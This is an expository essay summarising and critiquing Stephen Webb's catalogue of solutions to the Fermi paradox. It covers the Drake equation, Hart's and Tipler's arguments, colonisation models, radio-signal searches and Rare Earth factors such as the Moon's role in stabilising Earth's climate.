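# Stephen Webb's Seventy-Five Solutions to the Fermi Paradox

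## Fermi's question and how Webb sorts the answers

The Fermi paradox is the conflict between expecting to see signs of extraterrestrial civilizations and seeing none. In this debate, an extraterrestrial civilization is a non-human society with technology detectable across interstellar distances. The paradox is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch in 1950. Scientists and science fiction writers have offered answers ever since.

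Stephen Webb, a British physicist at the University of Portsmouth, collects those answers. He has a physics degree from Bristol and a doctorate in theoretical physics from Manchester, and he came across the paradox in a science fiction magazine in 1984. He published fifty answers in *Where Is Everybody?* (2002) and seventy-five in the second edition, *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens ... Where Is Everybody?* (2015). Webb calls every entry a "solution", though he doesn't believe most of them. He wrote for a general audience, and says on page 8 of the 2015 edition that the only mathematics a reader needs is exponential notation.

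### The lunch at Los Alamos

Most of what we know about the lunch comes from *Where Is Everybody?*, Eric Jones's 1985 report for the Los Alamos laboratory. Jones wrote to Fermi's three companions, the physicists Emil Konopinski, Edward Teller and Herbert York, and printed their replies. The group had been talking about flying saucers on the walk to Fuller Lodge. Konopinski mentioned a *New Yorker* cartoon in which little green men carry off New York's missing trash cans, and Fermi called this a very reasonable theory because it explained both the saucers and the missing trash cans. Later, at lunch, Fermi asked his question in the middle of a conversation about something else. Everybody laughed and understood that he meant extraterrestrials.

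The letters differ on Fermi's exact words and on the year. York thought the conversation took place in 1951, but the cartoon ran on 20 May 1950, and after Jones found it, Konopinski was certain the conversation was that summer.

York also remembered that Fermi estimated the chances of Earth-like planets, of life, of humans and of lasting technology, and concluded that visitors should have come long ago and many times over. He remembered less clearly that Fermi then suggested why none had, either because interstellar flight is impossible, because it is never worth the effort, or because technological civilizations die too soon. York told Jones to discount this part, but nothing in it suggests that Fermi thought nobody was out there. Robert Gray goes further, according to Centauri Dreams' *The Fermi Question* (2015), and holds that there is no paradox and that later writers misunderstood Fermi,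 who never published anything on interstellar travel.

Webb is aware of the complaint that the paradox is neither a paradox nor Fermi's (page 9). He would rather name it after Fermi and three others (page 26): the Russian rocket pioneer Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who set it out in 1933, and David Viewing and Michael Hart, who each did so in 1975. What Fermi had in mind at lunch doesn't affect whether the problem is real.

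### Two large numbers

On page 3 Webb describes the paradox as a competition between two large numbers. One is the number of places where life could start. If we adopt the Principle of Mediocrity, the assumption that nothing is special about Earth or the Solar System, the Galaxy should hold many millions of such places. The other is the age of the universe, 13.8 billion years, which would have given any civilization that started early an enormous lead over us.

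Webb compresses the age of the universe into a single year, so that one second represents 437 years (page 5). On this scale, Western science begins about a second before midnight on 31 December, and everything from the Wright brothers to the launch of Voyager 1 fits into the last fifth of a second. The earliest extraterrestrial civilizations could have appeared in early summer, which gives them about half a year to settle the whole Galaxy. Settling it would take a few hours.

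Places for life are not yet civilizations, and to get from one to the other Webb uses the Drake equation. The radio astronomer Frank Drake drew it up as the agenda for a 1961 meeting on the search for extraterrestrial intelligence:

N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

N is the number of communicating civilizations in the Galaxy now. R is the number of stars that form each year, fp the fraction of stars with planets, and ne the number of planets suitable for life around each such star. fl is the fraction of suitable planets on which life starts, fi the fraction of those on which intelligence develops, and fc the fraction of intelligent species that become able to communicate between the stars. L is the number of years they go on communicating.

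Webb imagines the values that Fermi might have chosen in an optimistic mood (pages 24 to 26): R = 1, fp = 0.5, ne = 2, fl = 1, fi = 1, fc = 0.1 and L = 1,000,000 years. That gives

N = 1 × 0.5 × 2 × 1 × 1 × 0.1 × 1,000,000 = 100,000

Webb prints a million, ten times too many, but the error doesn't affect the argument. The factors before L multiply to 0.1 a year, or one new civilization every ten years. If that rate had held for 5 billion years, 500 million civilizations would have arisen, and the argument requires only one of them to have spread.

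Not knowing the factors is a much bigger problem than the arithmetic. Webb jokes that astronomers are reasonably certain about R and have no idea about L (page 23). The value fl = 1 is also a guess. If fl were one in a million, which the equation doesn't rule out, and the other factors stayed the same, N would fall to 0.1 and we would expect to find nobody.

### Hart's argument, and the lemmings

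In *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, the astronomer Michael Hart (1975) starts from what he calls Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now. If such beings existed, he reasons, they would eventually have achieved space travel and colonized the Galaxy, as we have colonized the Earth, and so would have reached us. Since they aren't here, he concludes that they don't exist. Hart admits that this argument is incomplete, because something else might explain Fact A. Most of the paper argues against four kinds of alternative explanation.

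According to "physical explanations", space travel is too difficult. Hart replies that a ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would reach Sirius in 88 years. The crew could spend the trip frozen, or their descendants could finish it. If a third of the fusion energy became kinetic energy, the ship would need to carry about nine times its own weight in hydrogen fuel, which Hart considers modest.

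In "sociological explanations", extraterrestrials stay away because they prefer contemplation, have blown themselves up, or keep Earth as a wildlife preserve. But if the inhabitants of a planet of Vega had no interest in travel in 600,000 BC, they might well have changed their minds a thousand years later, or a thousand years after that. We also couldn't infer from their preferences what species around Procyon or Altair would do. Such an explanation must hold for every species at every time. If it holds for only 90 percent of them, it doesn't explain why colonists from the other 10 percent aren't here.

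A "temporal explanation" is that nobody has had time to get here. Hart imagines a species colonizing the hundred nearest stars, with each colony then sending out its own ships. If the frontier moves at a tenth of the speed of light, it crosses most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years, or about twice that if the colonists rest between trips for as long as the trips take. (In Webb's year, that is 25 or 50 minutes.) Hart allows 2 million years and treats this as one unit of time, which makes the Galaxy about 5,000 units old. If a temporal explanation were true, the first species to travel between the stars would have taken some 5,000 units to appear and we would be less than one unit behind it, which Hart calls a quite remarkable coincidence.

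Hart's remaining alternative is that visitors came and went. This would require explaining why nobody came earlier or stayed, and any explanation either relies on the same coincidence or faces the same problem with motives. He concludes that we are the first civilization in the Galaxy and that an extensive search for radio messages is probably a waste of money.

Hart's reply about motives is strong if there are ten thousand civilizations but much weaker if there are only three. He partly concedes this by allowing that one or two may have destroyed themselves and a few may never have travelled. His argument therefore works best against the claim that the Galaxy is crowded, which follows from optimistic values in the Drake equation. It also assumes that colonies keep founding new colonies, which several of Webb's solutions deny.

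Webb first met the dispute in two successive issues of *Isaac Asimov's Science Fiction Magazine*. In the first, the geologist Stephen Gillett argued, much as Hart had, that we are alone. A month later, Robert Freitas challenged this reasoning in *Fermi's Paradox* (1984) by applying it to lemmings. A lemming has about three litters a year with up to eight young in each. At that rate, the descendants of a single pair would weigh as much as all life on Earth in a little over six years. If lemmings exist, then, they should be all around us and we should see them. Freitas had never seen one, so the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that lemmings do not exist.

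The mistake is to treat "should be here" as "must be here". We can conclude from aliens' absence that they don't exist only if it's true that, if they existed, they must be here. Freitas (1985) made the same point in formal logic in *There Is No Fermi Paradox*: "not A" does not follow from "if A, then probably B" and "not B".

This argument is logically correct, but it weakens the paradox less than Freitas supposes. A failed expectation is still evidence against whatever led us to expect it. If you give even odds that others exist, and a 90 percent chance that we would have seen them if they did, then seeing nothing should lower your estimate that they exist to about one in eleven. Freitas answers that we have no statistics on extraterrestrials from which to get a figure like 90 percent. That's fair, but the dispute is then about how strong the expectation is.

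Freitas's complaint about the evidence is harder to dismiss. He estimated in 1985 that surveys could not have detected a probe of one to ten metres beyond the Earth's neighbourhood, and that 99.96 percent of the Solar System's surface area had not been examined finely enough to find one. Webb still grants in 2015 that we would have essentially no chance of noticing small probes in the Asteroid Belt (page 2). This weakens the claim that extraterrestrials aren't here, but it does less to explain why we see no large works of theirs elsewhere in the Galaxy, although Freitas argues that our telescopes would miss most of those too.

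Webb gives Gillett's reply in his notes (page 339). If Earth were empty except for lemmings, there would be lemmings everywhere. Lemmings don't spread everywhere because other species compete with them. We should therefore conclude from a garden without lemmings that Earth is full of living things, and we can see that it is. When we look into space, we don't see the competitors either. This answers the analogy well but doesn't address the point about "should". Webb sided with Freitas at first, mainly because there are so many stars, but Gillett's argument stuck in his mind and he now thinks that we are alone.

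### How the catalogue is built

Webb sorts his solutions by what each implies about where the extraterrestrials are. A 2003 review by the Serbian astronomer Milan Ćirković describes how the first edition of *If the Universe Is Teeming with Aliens... Where Is Everybody?* divided its fifty solutions, so readers can compare the two editions.

| Class | Solutions in 2015 | Number in 2015 | Number in 2002 |
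|---|---|---|---|
| They are (or were) here | 1–10 | 10 | 8 |
| They exist, but we have yet to see or hear from them | 11–50 | 40 | 22 |
| They don't exist | 51–74 | 24 | 19 |
| Webb's own view | 75 | 1 | 1 |

On page 7 Webb says the "they exist" class has 30 solutions, but the table of contents lists 40, the number needed to bring the total to 75. Alexander Cendrowski repeats the mistake in *If The Universe is Teeming with Aliens… Where is Everybody?* (2017), a review for the *Journal of Science Fiction*.

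The borders between the classes are loose in places. "Here" means the whole Solar System, except in Solutions 9 and 10, where it means the whole universe (page 31). The "they exist" class ranges from the distance between stars to civilizations that destroy themselves or hide. Hart treated "they have not had time to reach us" as one of four main kinds of explanation, but Webb makes it a single entry in this class, Solution 12.

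Webb doesn't claim the list is complete, and a colleague who read a late draft of the first edition sent him 101 solutions (page xi). The entries also overlap, because he sometimes repeats an idea in another form (page 7). A few are jokes, such as Solution 1, "They are here and they call themselves Hungarians", an old Los Alamos story about Teller, John von Neumann and their brilliant compatriots. The total of seventy-five therefore has no special meaning, and the number of entries in each class doesn't show which class is most likely to be right.

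Nobody found extraterrestrials between the 2002 and 2015 editions, but the science behind many entries advanced, so Webb revised the book (page 6). Astronomers had learned a great deal about planets around other stars and how planetary systems behave, and biologists about the limits to life. People had also proposed new solutions. The "they exist" class grew most, accounting for 18 of the net gain of 25 solutions. This is a little surprising, because the new science bears most directly on whether planets like ours are rare, a question that belongs under "they don't exist". Presumably much of that science went into rewriting old entries.

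### Other ways to sort, and what reviewers made of this one

Hart sorts explanations by what kept the extraterrestrials away. Nearly all of his physical, sociological and temporal explanations fall into Webb's "they exist" class, which helps to explain the size of that class. Webb includes UFOs as Solution 4, but Hart refuses to count them as an explanation of Fact A, because anyone who believes in alien spacecraft over Earth is denying Fact A.

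Ćirković (2009), in *Fermi's Paradox*, offers a more ambitious scheme, which sorts solutions by the assumption of ordinary science that each makes us give up. "Solipsist" solutions, in which extraterrestrials are here or have been, abandon what he calls naive realism, roughly the view that the world is as we observe it. "Rare Earth" solutions abandon Copernicanism, his name for the Principle of Mediocrity. "Neocatastrophic" solutions, in which sudden events have destroyed, delayed or transformed extraterrestrials, abandon gradualism, the idea that the present is the key to the past. A few ideas fit none of these categories and go into a separate section.

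The two schemes overlap a good deal but differ on some important cases. One is the proposal that gamma-ray bursts repeatedly wipe out complex life across much of the Galaxy, so that life there starts again at about the same time. In the first edition Webb filed this under "they don't exist". In his 2003 review, Ćirković objected that by Webb's own account the Galaxy might then hold tens of thousands of civilizations at about our stage. Another is the idea that other civilizations are too far away for their light to have reached us yet. Webb puts it in "they exist" (Solution 50). Ćirković considers it equivalent to saying that we are alone, and in 2009 he grouped it with Rare Earth.

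Ćirković adds a test that Webb's scheme lacks, borrowed from the astronomer and novelist David Brin. We should prefer solutions that need few separate causes. If every civilization destroys itself in a nuclear war, thousands of unconnected histories must all end the same way, whereas a single burst of gamma rays could affect many planets at once. The test generalizes Hart's complaint about motives, and it would have helped readers of Webb's longest chapter, which mixes plausible ideas with hopeless ones.

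In his review of the first edition, Ćirković made much the same criticism. He praised the book's breadth and called the division into three groups satisfactory. But he wanted each long chapter to end with a comparison of the main points for and against each solution, because a reader comes away feeling that many of them deserve similar credence. He found some entries unserious, including the one in which cloudy skies keep everyone else from developing science. He also thought some entries overlapped. "God exists" and "The universe is here for us" were the same idea in different chapters, and the zoo scenario was a special case of the interdict scenario, with both being special cases of "They have no desire to communicate". All five are still separate entries in the 2015 edition (Solutions 10, 51, 7, 8 and 32), which also keeps the cloudy skies entry (Solution 40).

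Cendrowski had a different worry, that the second edition's arrangement favours the solutions in which we are alone. Webb ends most of the entries in the earlier classes by saying he isn't convinced, so someone reading straight through may be tempted to skip to number 75. The design made sense to Cendrowski once he followed a suggestion in Webb's opening chapter and treated the entries as self-contained pieces to read in any order.

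## Solutions in which extraterrestrials exist

Solutions 1 to 50 all allow that someone else exists, or once did. They fall into six broad kinds.

| Kind of answer | Solutions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Here, or formerly here | 1–10 | UFOs (4), the zoo scenario (7) |
| Distance, time and motive | 11–21 | The stars are far away (11), they stay at home (19) |
| Probes | 22–24 | Self-replicating probes (22), machines that destroy other civilizations (24) |
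| Signals missed or not sent | 25–35 | We listen at the wrong frequency (26), everyone listens and no one transmits (31) |
| Catastrophe and confinement | 36–43 | Civilizations destroy themselves (36), cloudy skies (40) |
| Changed beyond recognition, or out of reach | 44–50 | Machine successors (45), the singularity (47) |

### One exception is enough

Most of these solutions must hold for nearly every civilization, because a single civilization that spread could fill the Galaxy. Hart applied this test to explanations based on motives, and Webb sets it at the start of his longest chapter (page 77). If each civilization independently has a 99 percent chance of staying at home, the chance that they all do is about 90 percent for ten civilizations and about 1 in 23,000 for a thousand.

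Solution 15, the "light cage", is a good argument that fails this test. Colin McInnes imagines a civilization whose population grows by 1 percent a year and which expands as a sphere to keep its population density constant. The volume of the sphere must also grow by 1 percent a year, so its radius must grow by a third of 1 percent. At a radius of 300 light years, the edge is therefore moving at one light year per year, the speed of light. It can't go faster, so the settlers run out of room and the civilization collapses, only a few thousand years after it set out. If its ships reach only a twentieth of the speed of light, the limit is 15 light years. Webb finds this gloomy but rather plausible, though he asks whether at least one civilization would see the trap and slow its growth (pages 102 to 104).

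Webb makes the same objection to Solution 20, in which extraterrestrials retreat into virtual reality. He guesses that many of us would do so if we could, but sees no reason why every intelligent species should (page 113). To resolve the paradox, self-destruction would also have to happen before a civilization built its first self-replicating probe, because the probe's descendants could then explore the Galaxy without the civilization (page 109).

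Solutions based on physics, such as the impossibility of interstellar travel (Solution 11), would apply to every civilization, whatever its motives. But Webb describes several methods of travel that break no known physical law, including a sail pushed by a laser, which might reach three-tenths of the speed of light (page 83). He adds that distance alone wouldn't explain why we hear no signals.

Solution 12 is that extraterrestrials haven't had time to reach us. Whether they have depends less on the speed of their ships than on how long colonies take to grow and send out ships of their own. Ian Crawford calculated that settlers could fill the Galaxy in as little as 3.75 million years. Eric Jones first estimated 5 million years and later preferred 60 million. William Newman and Carl Sagan assumed almost no population growth and found that a civilization would have to last 13 billion years to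 reach us. Webb says many people would find Newman and Sagan's growth rates too low, and that the two neglected the Galaxy's rotation, which would spread the colonies faster. He concludes that extraterrestrials have had "time enough", since they have had billions of years (pages 91 to 93).

A few of the "here" solutions also escape this objection, because they require only one set of visitors, but the evidence for them is weak. Webb's best point against UFOs (Solution 4) comes from the sceptic Robert Sheaffer, who found that the share of sightings nobody can explain is about the same in years with many sightings as in years with few. We would expect this if the unexplained cases were ordinary mistakes, but not if they were alien craft (page 39). Solution 6 is that life on Earth descends from microbes that another civilization deliberately sent here, as Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel suggested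 in 1973. This would explain why all life shares one genetic code, and why many enzymes need molybdenum, a metal that is rare on Earth. Biochemists have more ordinary explanations for both, so Webb considers the evidence weak (page 61). Even if Crick and Orgel were right, we would learn only that another civilization existed billions of years ago.

### The zoo and the planetarium

John Ball proposed the zoo scenario (Solution 7) in 1973. He assumed that civilizations are common, that the most advanced control the rest, and that they have set Earth aside as we set aside wildlife reserves. In his scenario, they watch us and make sure that we don't notice.

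Webb objects that the embargo fails as soon as one civilization breaks it (page 63). It also doesn't explain why nobody settled Earth long before complex life appeared. Even if every civilization were hiding from us, the embargo wouldn't explain why they would stop building and communicating everywhere else in the Galaxy.

The first two objections have replies. Ball's scenario doesn't require every civilization to agree, as long as the strongest can enforce the rule. Martyn Fogg's interdict scenario (Solution 8), from 1987, deals with the early Earth. In his model, civilizations fill the Galaxy before the Solar System forms and then enter a long, peaceful era in which knowledge is the most valuable resource. They leave every planet with life alone, even if it has only microbes, because of the information it will eventually produce. Fogg estimates that this would put only 0.6 percent of stars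 off limits. Webb doubts that any group of civilizations could maintain such a rule across the Galaxy, because a message would take 100,000 years to cross it and the stars keep changing neighbours as they orbit (pages 64 and 65).

An alien spacecraft over London or a stray radio message would count against the zoo scenario, in which aliens are supposed to stay hidden from us. But continued silence can't favour a zoo over an empty Galaxy, since we would find nothing in either case. This is why Webb calls the zoo a scenario and keeps the word "hypothesis" for ideas that we can test (page 61). Even a spacecraft sighting wouldn't count against James Deardorff's "leaky embargo", because his aliens do make contact, but only with people whom scientists won't believe.

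In the planetarium hypothesis (Solution 9), the novelist Stephen Baxter asks whether we live in a simulation that a civilization built to make the universe look empty. A single civilization could do this if it had enough energy. The most information an object can hold, in bits, is about 2.5 × 10⁴³ times its mass in kilograms times its radius in metres. Physicists can use this limit to calculate the energy needed for a perfect simulation, meaning one that no experiment could distinguish from the real thing.

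How much a civilization could simulate depends on its place on the Kardashev scale, which ranks civilizations by whether they can use the energy of a planet (type I), a star (type II) or a galaxy (type III). A type I civilization could simulate about 10,000 square kilometres of the Earth's surface, up to a height of one kilometre. A type II civilization's simulation could have fooled Columbus, but perhaps not Captain Cook. A type III civilization could simulate a sphere with a radius of about 100 astronomical units, or 100 times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. By June 2014 Voyager 1 was 127 units from the Sun, beyond that radius, and had not met a boundary. Webb concludes that we don't live in a perfect simulation (page 69).

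The calculation rules out only a perfect simulation. Instead of simulating every atom in all that space, the builders could fake the faint radio signal that Voyager sends to Earth. Webb accepts that a less detailed simulation is possible, though we might notice an inconsistency in it. The calculation also assumes that the builders are subject to our laws of physics, which nobody inside a simulation could check.

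### Colonies that stop

Solution 13 is the most interesting attempt to resolve the paradox without assuming that all civilizations share a motive. Geoffrey Landis assumes that interstellar travel is possible but hard, so a civilization can settle only the nearest suitable stars. Its colonies become independent, and nobody can take over a world that others have settled. Each colony either founds others, with probability p, or never does.

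Whether settlement continues forever depends on p, the probability that a colony founds others. If the stars form a cubic grid, each has six neighbours, and a colony has at most five left to settle because it was founded from the sixth. If all five were always free, settlement could continue forever as long as p was at least 0.2. But colonies compete for the same stars, which raises the threshold to 0.311 in simulations.

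Below the threshold, every wave of settlement dies out, leaving an island of colonies whose outermost members have all stopped expanding. At the threshold, there are settled and empty regions of every size. Above it, settlement spreads without end but leaves small holes, each surrounded by colonies that have stopped expanding (page 96). Earth could lie outside the islands in the first case, in a large empty region in the second, or in one of the holes in the third.

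Landis takes p to be one-third and counts five suitable stars within 30 light years of us, which puts the Galaxy close to the threshold. This suits his argument, because well above the threshold the holes are rare and we would be unlikely to live in one. But Webb says we have no idea what p is. He also wonders why a civilization that can travel 50 light years could never travel 100, and he remains unconvinced (page 98).

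Landis's holes are permanent because his colonies never die or change their minds. Webb reports that if colonies can do both, the holes disappear and the Galaxy eventually fills up. *The Fermi Paradox and the Aurora Effect* (Carroll-Nellenback et al., 2019) models settlements with limited lifetimes and moving stars that carry them close to new targets. In this model, settlers can still cross the Galaxy in much less than its age, but the Galaxy can reach a steady state in which only some suitable worlds are occupied.

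Settlements can stop increasing in number before they fill the Galaxy. Suppose that a settlement surrounded by empty worlds would found two others before it died. Once half of all suitable worlds are occupied, half of its attempts fail, so each settlement only replaces itself. If it could have founded ten, growth would stop when nine-tenths of suitable worlds were occupied. Earth could therefore go unvisited for a long time in an inhabited Galaxy, if settlements don't last too long or spread too easily. This is a better answer than Landis's because it doesn't need permanent barriers.

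Webb's remaining complaint applies to all these models. Colonies would surely talk to each other, so why haven't we overheard them?

### Signals missed or never sent

In Solution 31, everyone is listening and no one is transmitting. Transmitting takes more power than listening, may bring no reply for centuries and, unlike listening, reveals a civilization's location. If every civilization reasons this way, the Galaxy will be silent even if it is full of radio telescopes. Humans have mostly behaved this way, searching for more than half a century but sending only a few deliberate messages.

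One civilization sending deliberate signals would be enough to break the silence, but unintended signals might also do so, since technology leaks radio waves. *Isolating Broadband Radio Technosignatures (BRaTs)* (2026) proposes a search for the combined leakage of a whole planet. Planets with magnetic fields also emit radio waves naturally, but a planet would need a field of at least 350 gauss to do so at frequencies of 1 to 10 gigahertz. Jupiter's field is about 14 gauss, and the theoretical maximum is around 100, so astronomers could distinguish leakage from natural emission at those frequencies.

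Signals may also arrive in a form that we don't look for, a possibility close to Solution 34. Most radio searches look for extremely narrow tones, about 1 hertz wide or less, because these are easy to tell from natural sources. According to *Exo–IPM Scattering as a Hidden Gatekeeper of Narrowband Technosignatures* (Gajjar and Brown, 2026), a tone may widen before it leaves its own planetary system. Turbulence in the wind of charged gas from the star scatters the tone and shifts parts of it to slightly different frequencies, which spreads its power over a wider band.

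Gajjar and Brown based their model on signals from spacecraft in the Solar System and then simulated a million nearby systems. Three-quarters of the stars were M-dwarfs, the small, faint stars that make up most of the Galaxy's stars. At 1 gigahertz, about 70 percent of systems widened the tone by more than 1 hertz, and over 30 percent widened it by more than 10 hertz. A tone that widens from 1 hertz to 10 keeps only about 6 percent of its peak strength, so a standard search could miss it. The widening is about 16 times greater at 100 megahertz. Eruptions from the star can widen the tone far more, but fewer than 3 percent of observations would coincide with one.

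This explanation works whatever the senders want, which is an advantage over Solution 31. But it couldn't hide many transmitting systems. About 30 percent of the simulated systems widened the tone by less than 1 hertz. If ten such systems were transmitting, there would be only about a 3 percent chance that all of them widened it by at least 1 hertz. Gajjar and Brown suggest that the effect contributed to the silence but haven't yet worked out how much past searches missed. Future searches can recover some of the lost sensitivity by looking for wider tones, as *All-Sky Ultra-Narrowband Spectral Imaging with the OVRO-LWA* (2026) recommends.

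### Probes that copy themselves

A civilization that can send machines needs radio less. Solution 22 starts from a design by the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed in the 1940s how a machine could copy itself. The machine has a constructor, which can build anything it has instructions for, and a program that holds the instructions. The constructor copies the program, builds a second constructor with an empty memory, and then puts the copy in that memory.

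In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilization could explore the Galaxy with self-replicating probes. It would build a few small probes and launch them at nearby stars. Each probe would use asteroids or comets to copy itself, and some of the copies would leave for other stars, so the builders would pay only for the first few. At one-fortieth of the speed of light, probes would cross the Galaxy's 100,000 light years in 4 million years. Later studies give 5 to 10 million. Tipler concluded that extraterrestrials don't exist, because if they did, their spaceships would already be in the Solar System.

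Copying errors are one reason a civilization might hesitate to build self-replicating probes. The probes would evolve over many generations, and one might return home and fail to recognize its builders' planet. Webb's gut feeling is that anyone able to build such a probe could also build in safeguards, and he doubts that every civilization would decline the risk (pages 119 and 120). He thinks self-replicating probes make the paradox harder to resolve.

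The best reply to Tipler is that probes might be in the Solar System without our having noticed, because by Freitas's estimate we have searched little of it. Webb answers that we would surely have noticed a self-replicating probe built for colonization (page 119). That is true of a machine that takes planets apart, but a probe that made ten copies from a small asteroid and then switched itself off would be as hard to find as any other piece of metal. Tipler's argument is therefore strong only against probes that multiply without limit.

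We can at least search the Moon for alien objects. The Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter has photographed details there as small as 50 centimetres, and an object more than a few metres across would stay exposed on the surface for hundreds of millions of years (page 45).

### Machine successors

In Solution 45, machines replace the biological species that built them, or people move their minds into computers. Solution 47 adds the singularity, the idea that machines able to improve themselves would quickly become too intelligent for us to predict or understand.

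In Solution 21 (page 114), Webb gives Ćirković's argument for why extraterrestrials might be silent. Much of our urge to expand may come from biology, and machines have no genes to pass on and no infants to protect. They might measure success by how much computing they can do rather than how much space they control. John Smart's transcension hypothesis (Solution 48) goes further, with advanced civilizations turning inward towards ever denser and more efficient computing. If the singularity produces minds that we can't understand, we may not recognize anything they do.

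Webb isn't sure that selection pressures would end with biology. His doubt is reasonable, because machines that copied themselves and spread would soon outnumber those that didn't. A civilization that values computing also has a reason to expand. Anders Sandberg, Stuart Armstrong and Ćirković point out that computing takes less energy at lower temperatures, so a civilization that waited a trillion years for the universe to cool could do about 10³⁰ times as much computing with the same energy. But in their account, civilizations colonize part of the universe to secure raw materials before going dormant (page 78).

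A weakness of the singularity solution is that we could detect a civilization without understanding it. Machines that used most of a galaxy's starlight would give off heat, and a search of infrared data from the WISE space telescope found no obvious case of this.

In *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, Ivliev (2026) applies the one-exception test to machines. He responds to the astrophysicist Sergei Popov, who argues that rational AI would give up on galactic expansion if the motives for it were prestige and romance. Ivliev agrees about empires but thinks some civilizations would still want backups in case of disaster at home. A 10-kilogram probe moving at a hundredth of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 12.5 gigawatt-hours, about what a large power station produces in half a day, and could cross the Galaxy in 10 million years.

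He expresses the choice as an inequality, pV > c, where p is the chance of a disaster that would wipe out a civilization without backups, V is the value the civilization places on surviving, and c is the cost of the probes. Since c is tiny, he expects at least some civilizations to send probes. We have found none, so he concludes that probably no old civilization within reach of us ever ran self-extending industry in space with AI.

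The inequality leaves out the danger that the probes might pose. A bigger problem is that Ivliev expects them to be small, dormant and hard to see, so our failure to find one is weak evidence that none are here. He admits that an inactive probe could be very hard to detect, but considers it simpler to suppose that none came. He says careful searches of the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits would test this more directly than looking for the waste heat of galactic empires.

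## Solutions in which extraterrestrials do not exist

Solutions 51 to 74 imply that there are no other civilizations, so they need no theory of what such civilizations want. Each makes at least one factor in the Drake equation tiny (page 213). Several come from *Rare Earth*, in which the geologist Peter Ward and the astronomer Donald Brownlee argued that complex life might be unusual. Webb discusses their points separately because people have offered each one on its own as an answer to the paradox.

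Most of these solutions describe a hurdle between a young galaxy and a civilization with radio telescopes.

| Hurdle | Solutions | How it stands |
|---|---|---|
| The right time and place | 53, 58, 60 | Mostly lowered |
| A suitable planet | 54–57 | Lowered |
| A planet that stays suitable | 59, 61–63, 74 | Open |
| The origin of life | 64–66 | Open, with some evidence that life starts quickly |
| Complex cells | 67 | Open |
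| Tools, technology, intelligence, language | 68–71 | Open |
| Science, consciousness | 72, 73 | Weak as explanations |

Solutions 51 and 52 are more general arguments about probability.

### The right time and place

Perhaps no civilization could have evolved much before ours. Mario Livio points out that life as we know it needs carbon, and calculates that production by the stars that supply most of it peaked a little under 7 billion years ago (Solution 53). He infers that no civilization is more than about 3 billion years older than ours. Webb replies that 3 billion years is plenty of time to colonize the Galaxy (page 226).

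Solution 58 is that the Galaxy has only recently built up enough heavy elements for life. But the star HIP 102152 has nearly the same chemical composition as the Sun and is 3.6 billion years older. Small planets also seem to form just as readily around stars with fewer heavy elements (pages 239 and 240).

Exploding stars might have kept extraterrestrial civilizations from developing (Solution 60). A supernova within 30 light years could strip away most of a planet's ozone, but it would threaten only nearby planets. Gamma-ray bursts reach much further, and James Annis proposed that they could sterilize the whole Galaxy. Webb doubts this because a burst releases most of its energy in less than a minute, so a planet shields the half of its surface that faces away (page 248).

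### A suitable planet

"Planetary systems are rare" (Solution 54) is the solution that evidence has most clearly ruled out. Astronomers once took seriously the idea that planets form when two stars nearly collide, and one early estimate was only ten planetary systems per galaxy. By the time Webb wrote his second edition, astronomers had confirmed 1,779 planets around other stars, and he kept the solution only as a "historical curiosity" (page 227).

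Evidence has also weakened the case for two other planetary obstacles. Solution 55 is that rocky planets are rare because they need a nearby gamma-ray burst to melt dust into dense droplets like those that helped to form ours. Radioactive dating suggests that the droplets formed over about three million years, which points to an ordinary process rather than a single burst. Solution 56 is that Earth got its oceans by luck, perhaps from a late bombardment by comets. However, a crystal from Western Australia formed in the presence of water 4.404 billion years ago, long before that bombardment.

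Hart calculated that a planet could keep liquid water for billions of years only if it orbited at between 0.95 and 1.01 times the Earth's distance from the Sun (Solution 57). Later models by James Kasting and colleagues, which include the recycling of carbon dioxide, extend the outer limit to 1.15. Observations suggest that about one in five Sun-like stars has an Earth-sized planet in its habitable zone, the region where liquid water could exist (page 238). There could be billions of these planets, though not all of them will have water.

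We know much less about how many planets stay habitable. Plate tectonics, the slow movement of the Earth's crust, helps control the planet's temperature (Solution 62). Rain removes carbon dioxide from the air and weathers rock, and the products end up on the seafloor. The moving plates carry them down into the Earth, and volcanoes return the carbon dioxide to the air. When the planet warms, weathering speeds up and removes more of the gas, which cools the planet. Nobody has a good enough theory to say how often other planets have this system, or whether something else could do the same job. Webb guesses that a lack of plate tectonics couldn't resolve the paradox by itself (page 260).

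Asteroid impacts and global freezes may wipe out complex life on most planets (Solution 61), but they may also be necessary for evolution to continue. John Cramer suggests that Jupiter sends asteroids toward Earth at about the ideal rate (Solution 59). With only Earth's history to go on, we can't tell which effect matters more.

### The Moon and the steady climate

The Moon is unusually large for its planet, with 1/81 of the Earth's mass, and probably formed when a body the size of Mars struck the young Earth. If such collisions are rare, so are moons like ours (Solution 63). Their rarity could matter because the Moon's gravity steadies the tilt of the Earth's axis, which varies by only about 1.5 degrees either way. Mars has no large moon, and its tilt might have ranged from 0 to 60 degrees over the past 10 million years. Similar changes on Earth would have caused extreme swings in climate.

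The geophysicist David Waltham found a limit to how large the Moon could be and still keep the Earth's tilt stable (Solution 74, pages 327 and 328). The Earth's axis wobbles like a spinning top, once every 26,000 years. Tides slow the Earth's rotation and push the Moon outwards, and both changes slow the wobble. In about 1.5 billion years, each wobble will take about 50,000 years, the same as a cycle in the orbits of the planets. Small pushes in time with the wobble will then build up and make the tilt chaotic.

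A larger Moon would bring the instability on sooner. In Waltham's models, it would be starting about now if the Moon's radius were just 10 kilometres greater and the young Earth's day had been 10 minutes longer.

To explain why the Moon is so close to the limit, Waltham compares it to a car on a British motorway, which is probably going at nearly 70 miles per hour because drivers are in a hurry but don't want to break the law. He suspects that complex life benefits from a large Moon for some other reason, perhaps because it makes ice ages milder and less frequent. Webb calls the argument persuasive but speculative.

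The Moon is part of the larger puzzle of Earth's stable climate. When life began, the Sun gave off only about 70 percent of its present heat, yet Earth already had oceans. As the Sun brightened, the atmosphere lost greenhouse gases at about the right rate to compensate. According to James Lovelock's Gaia hypothesis, life regulates the climate. Waltham thinks we may simply have been lucky, and the Moon's size supports his case because life could not have affected it.

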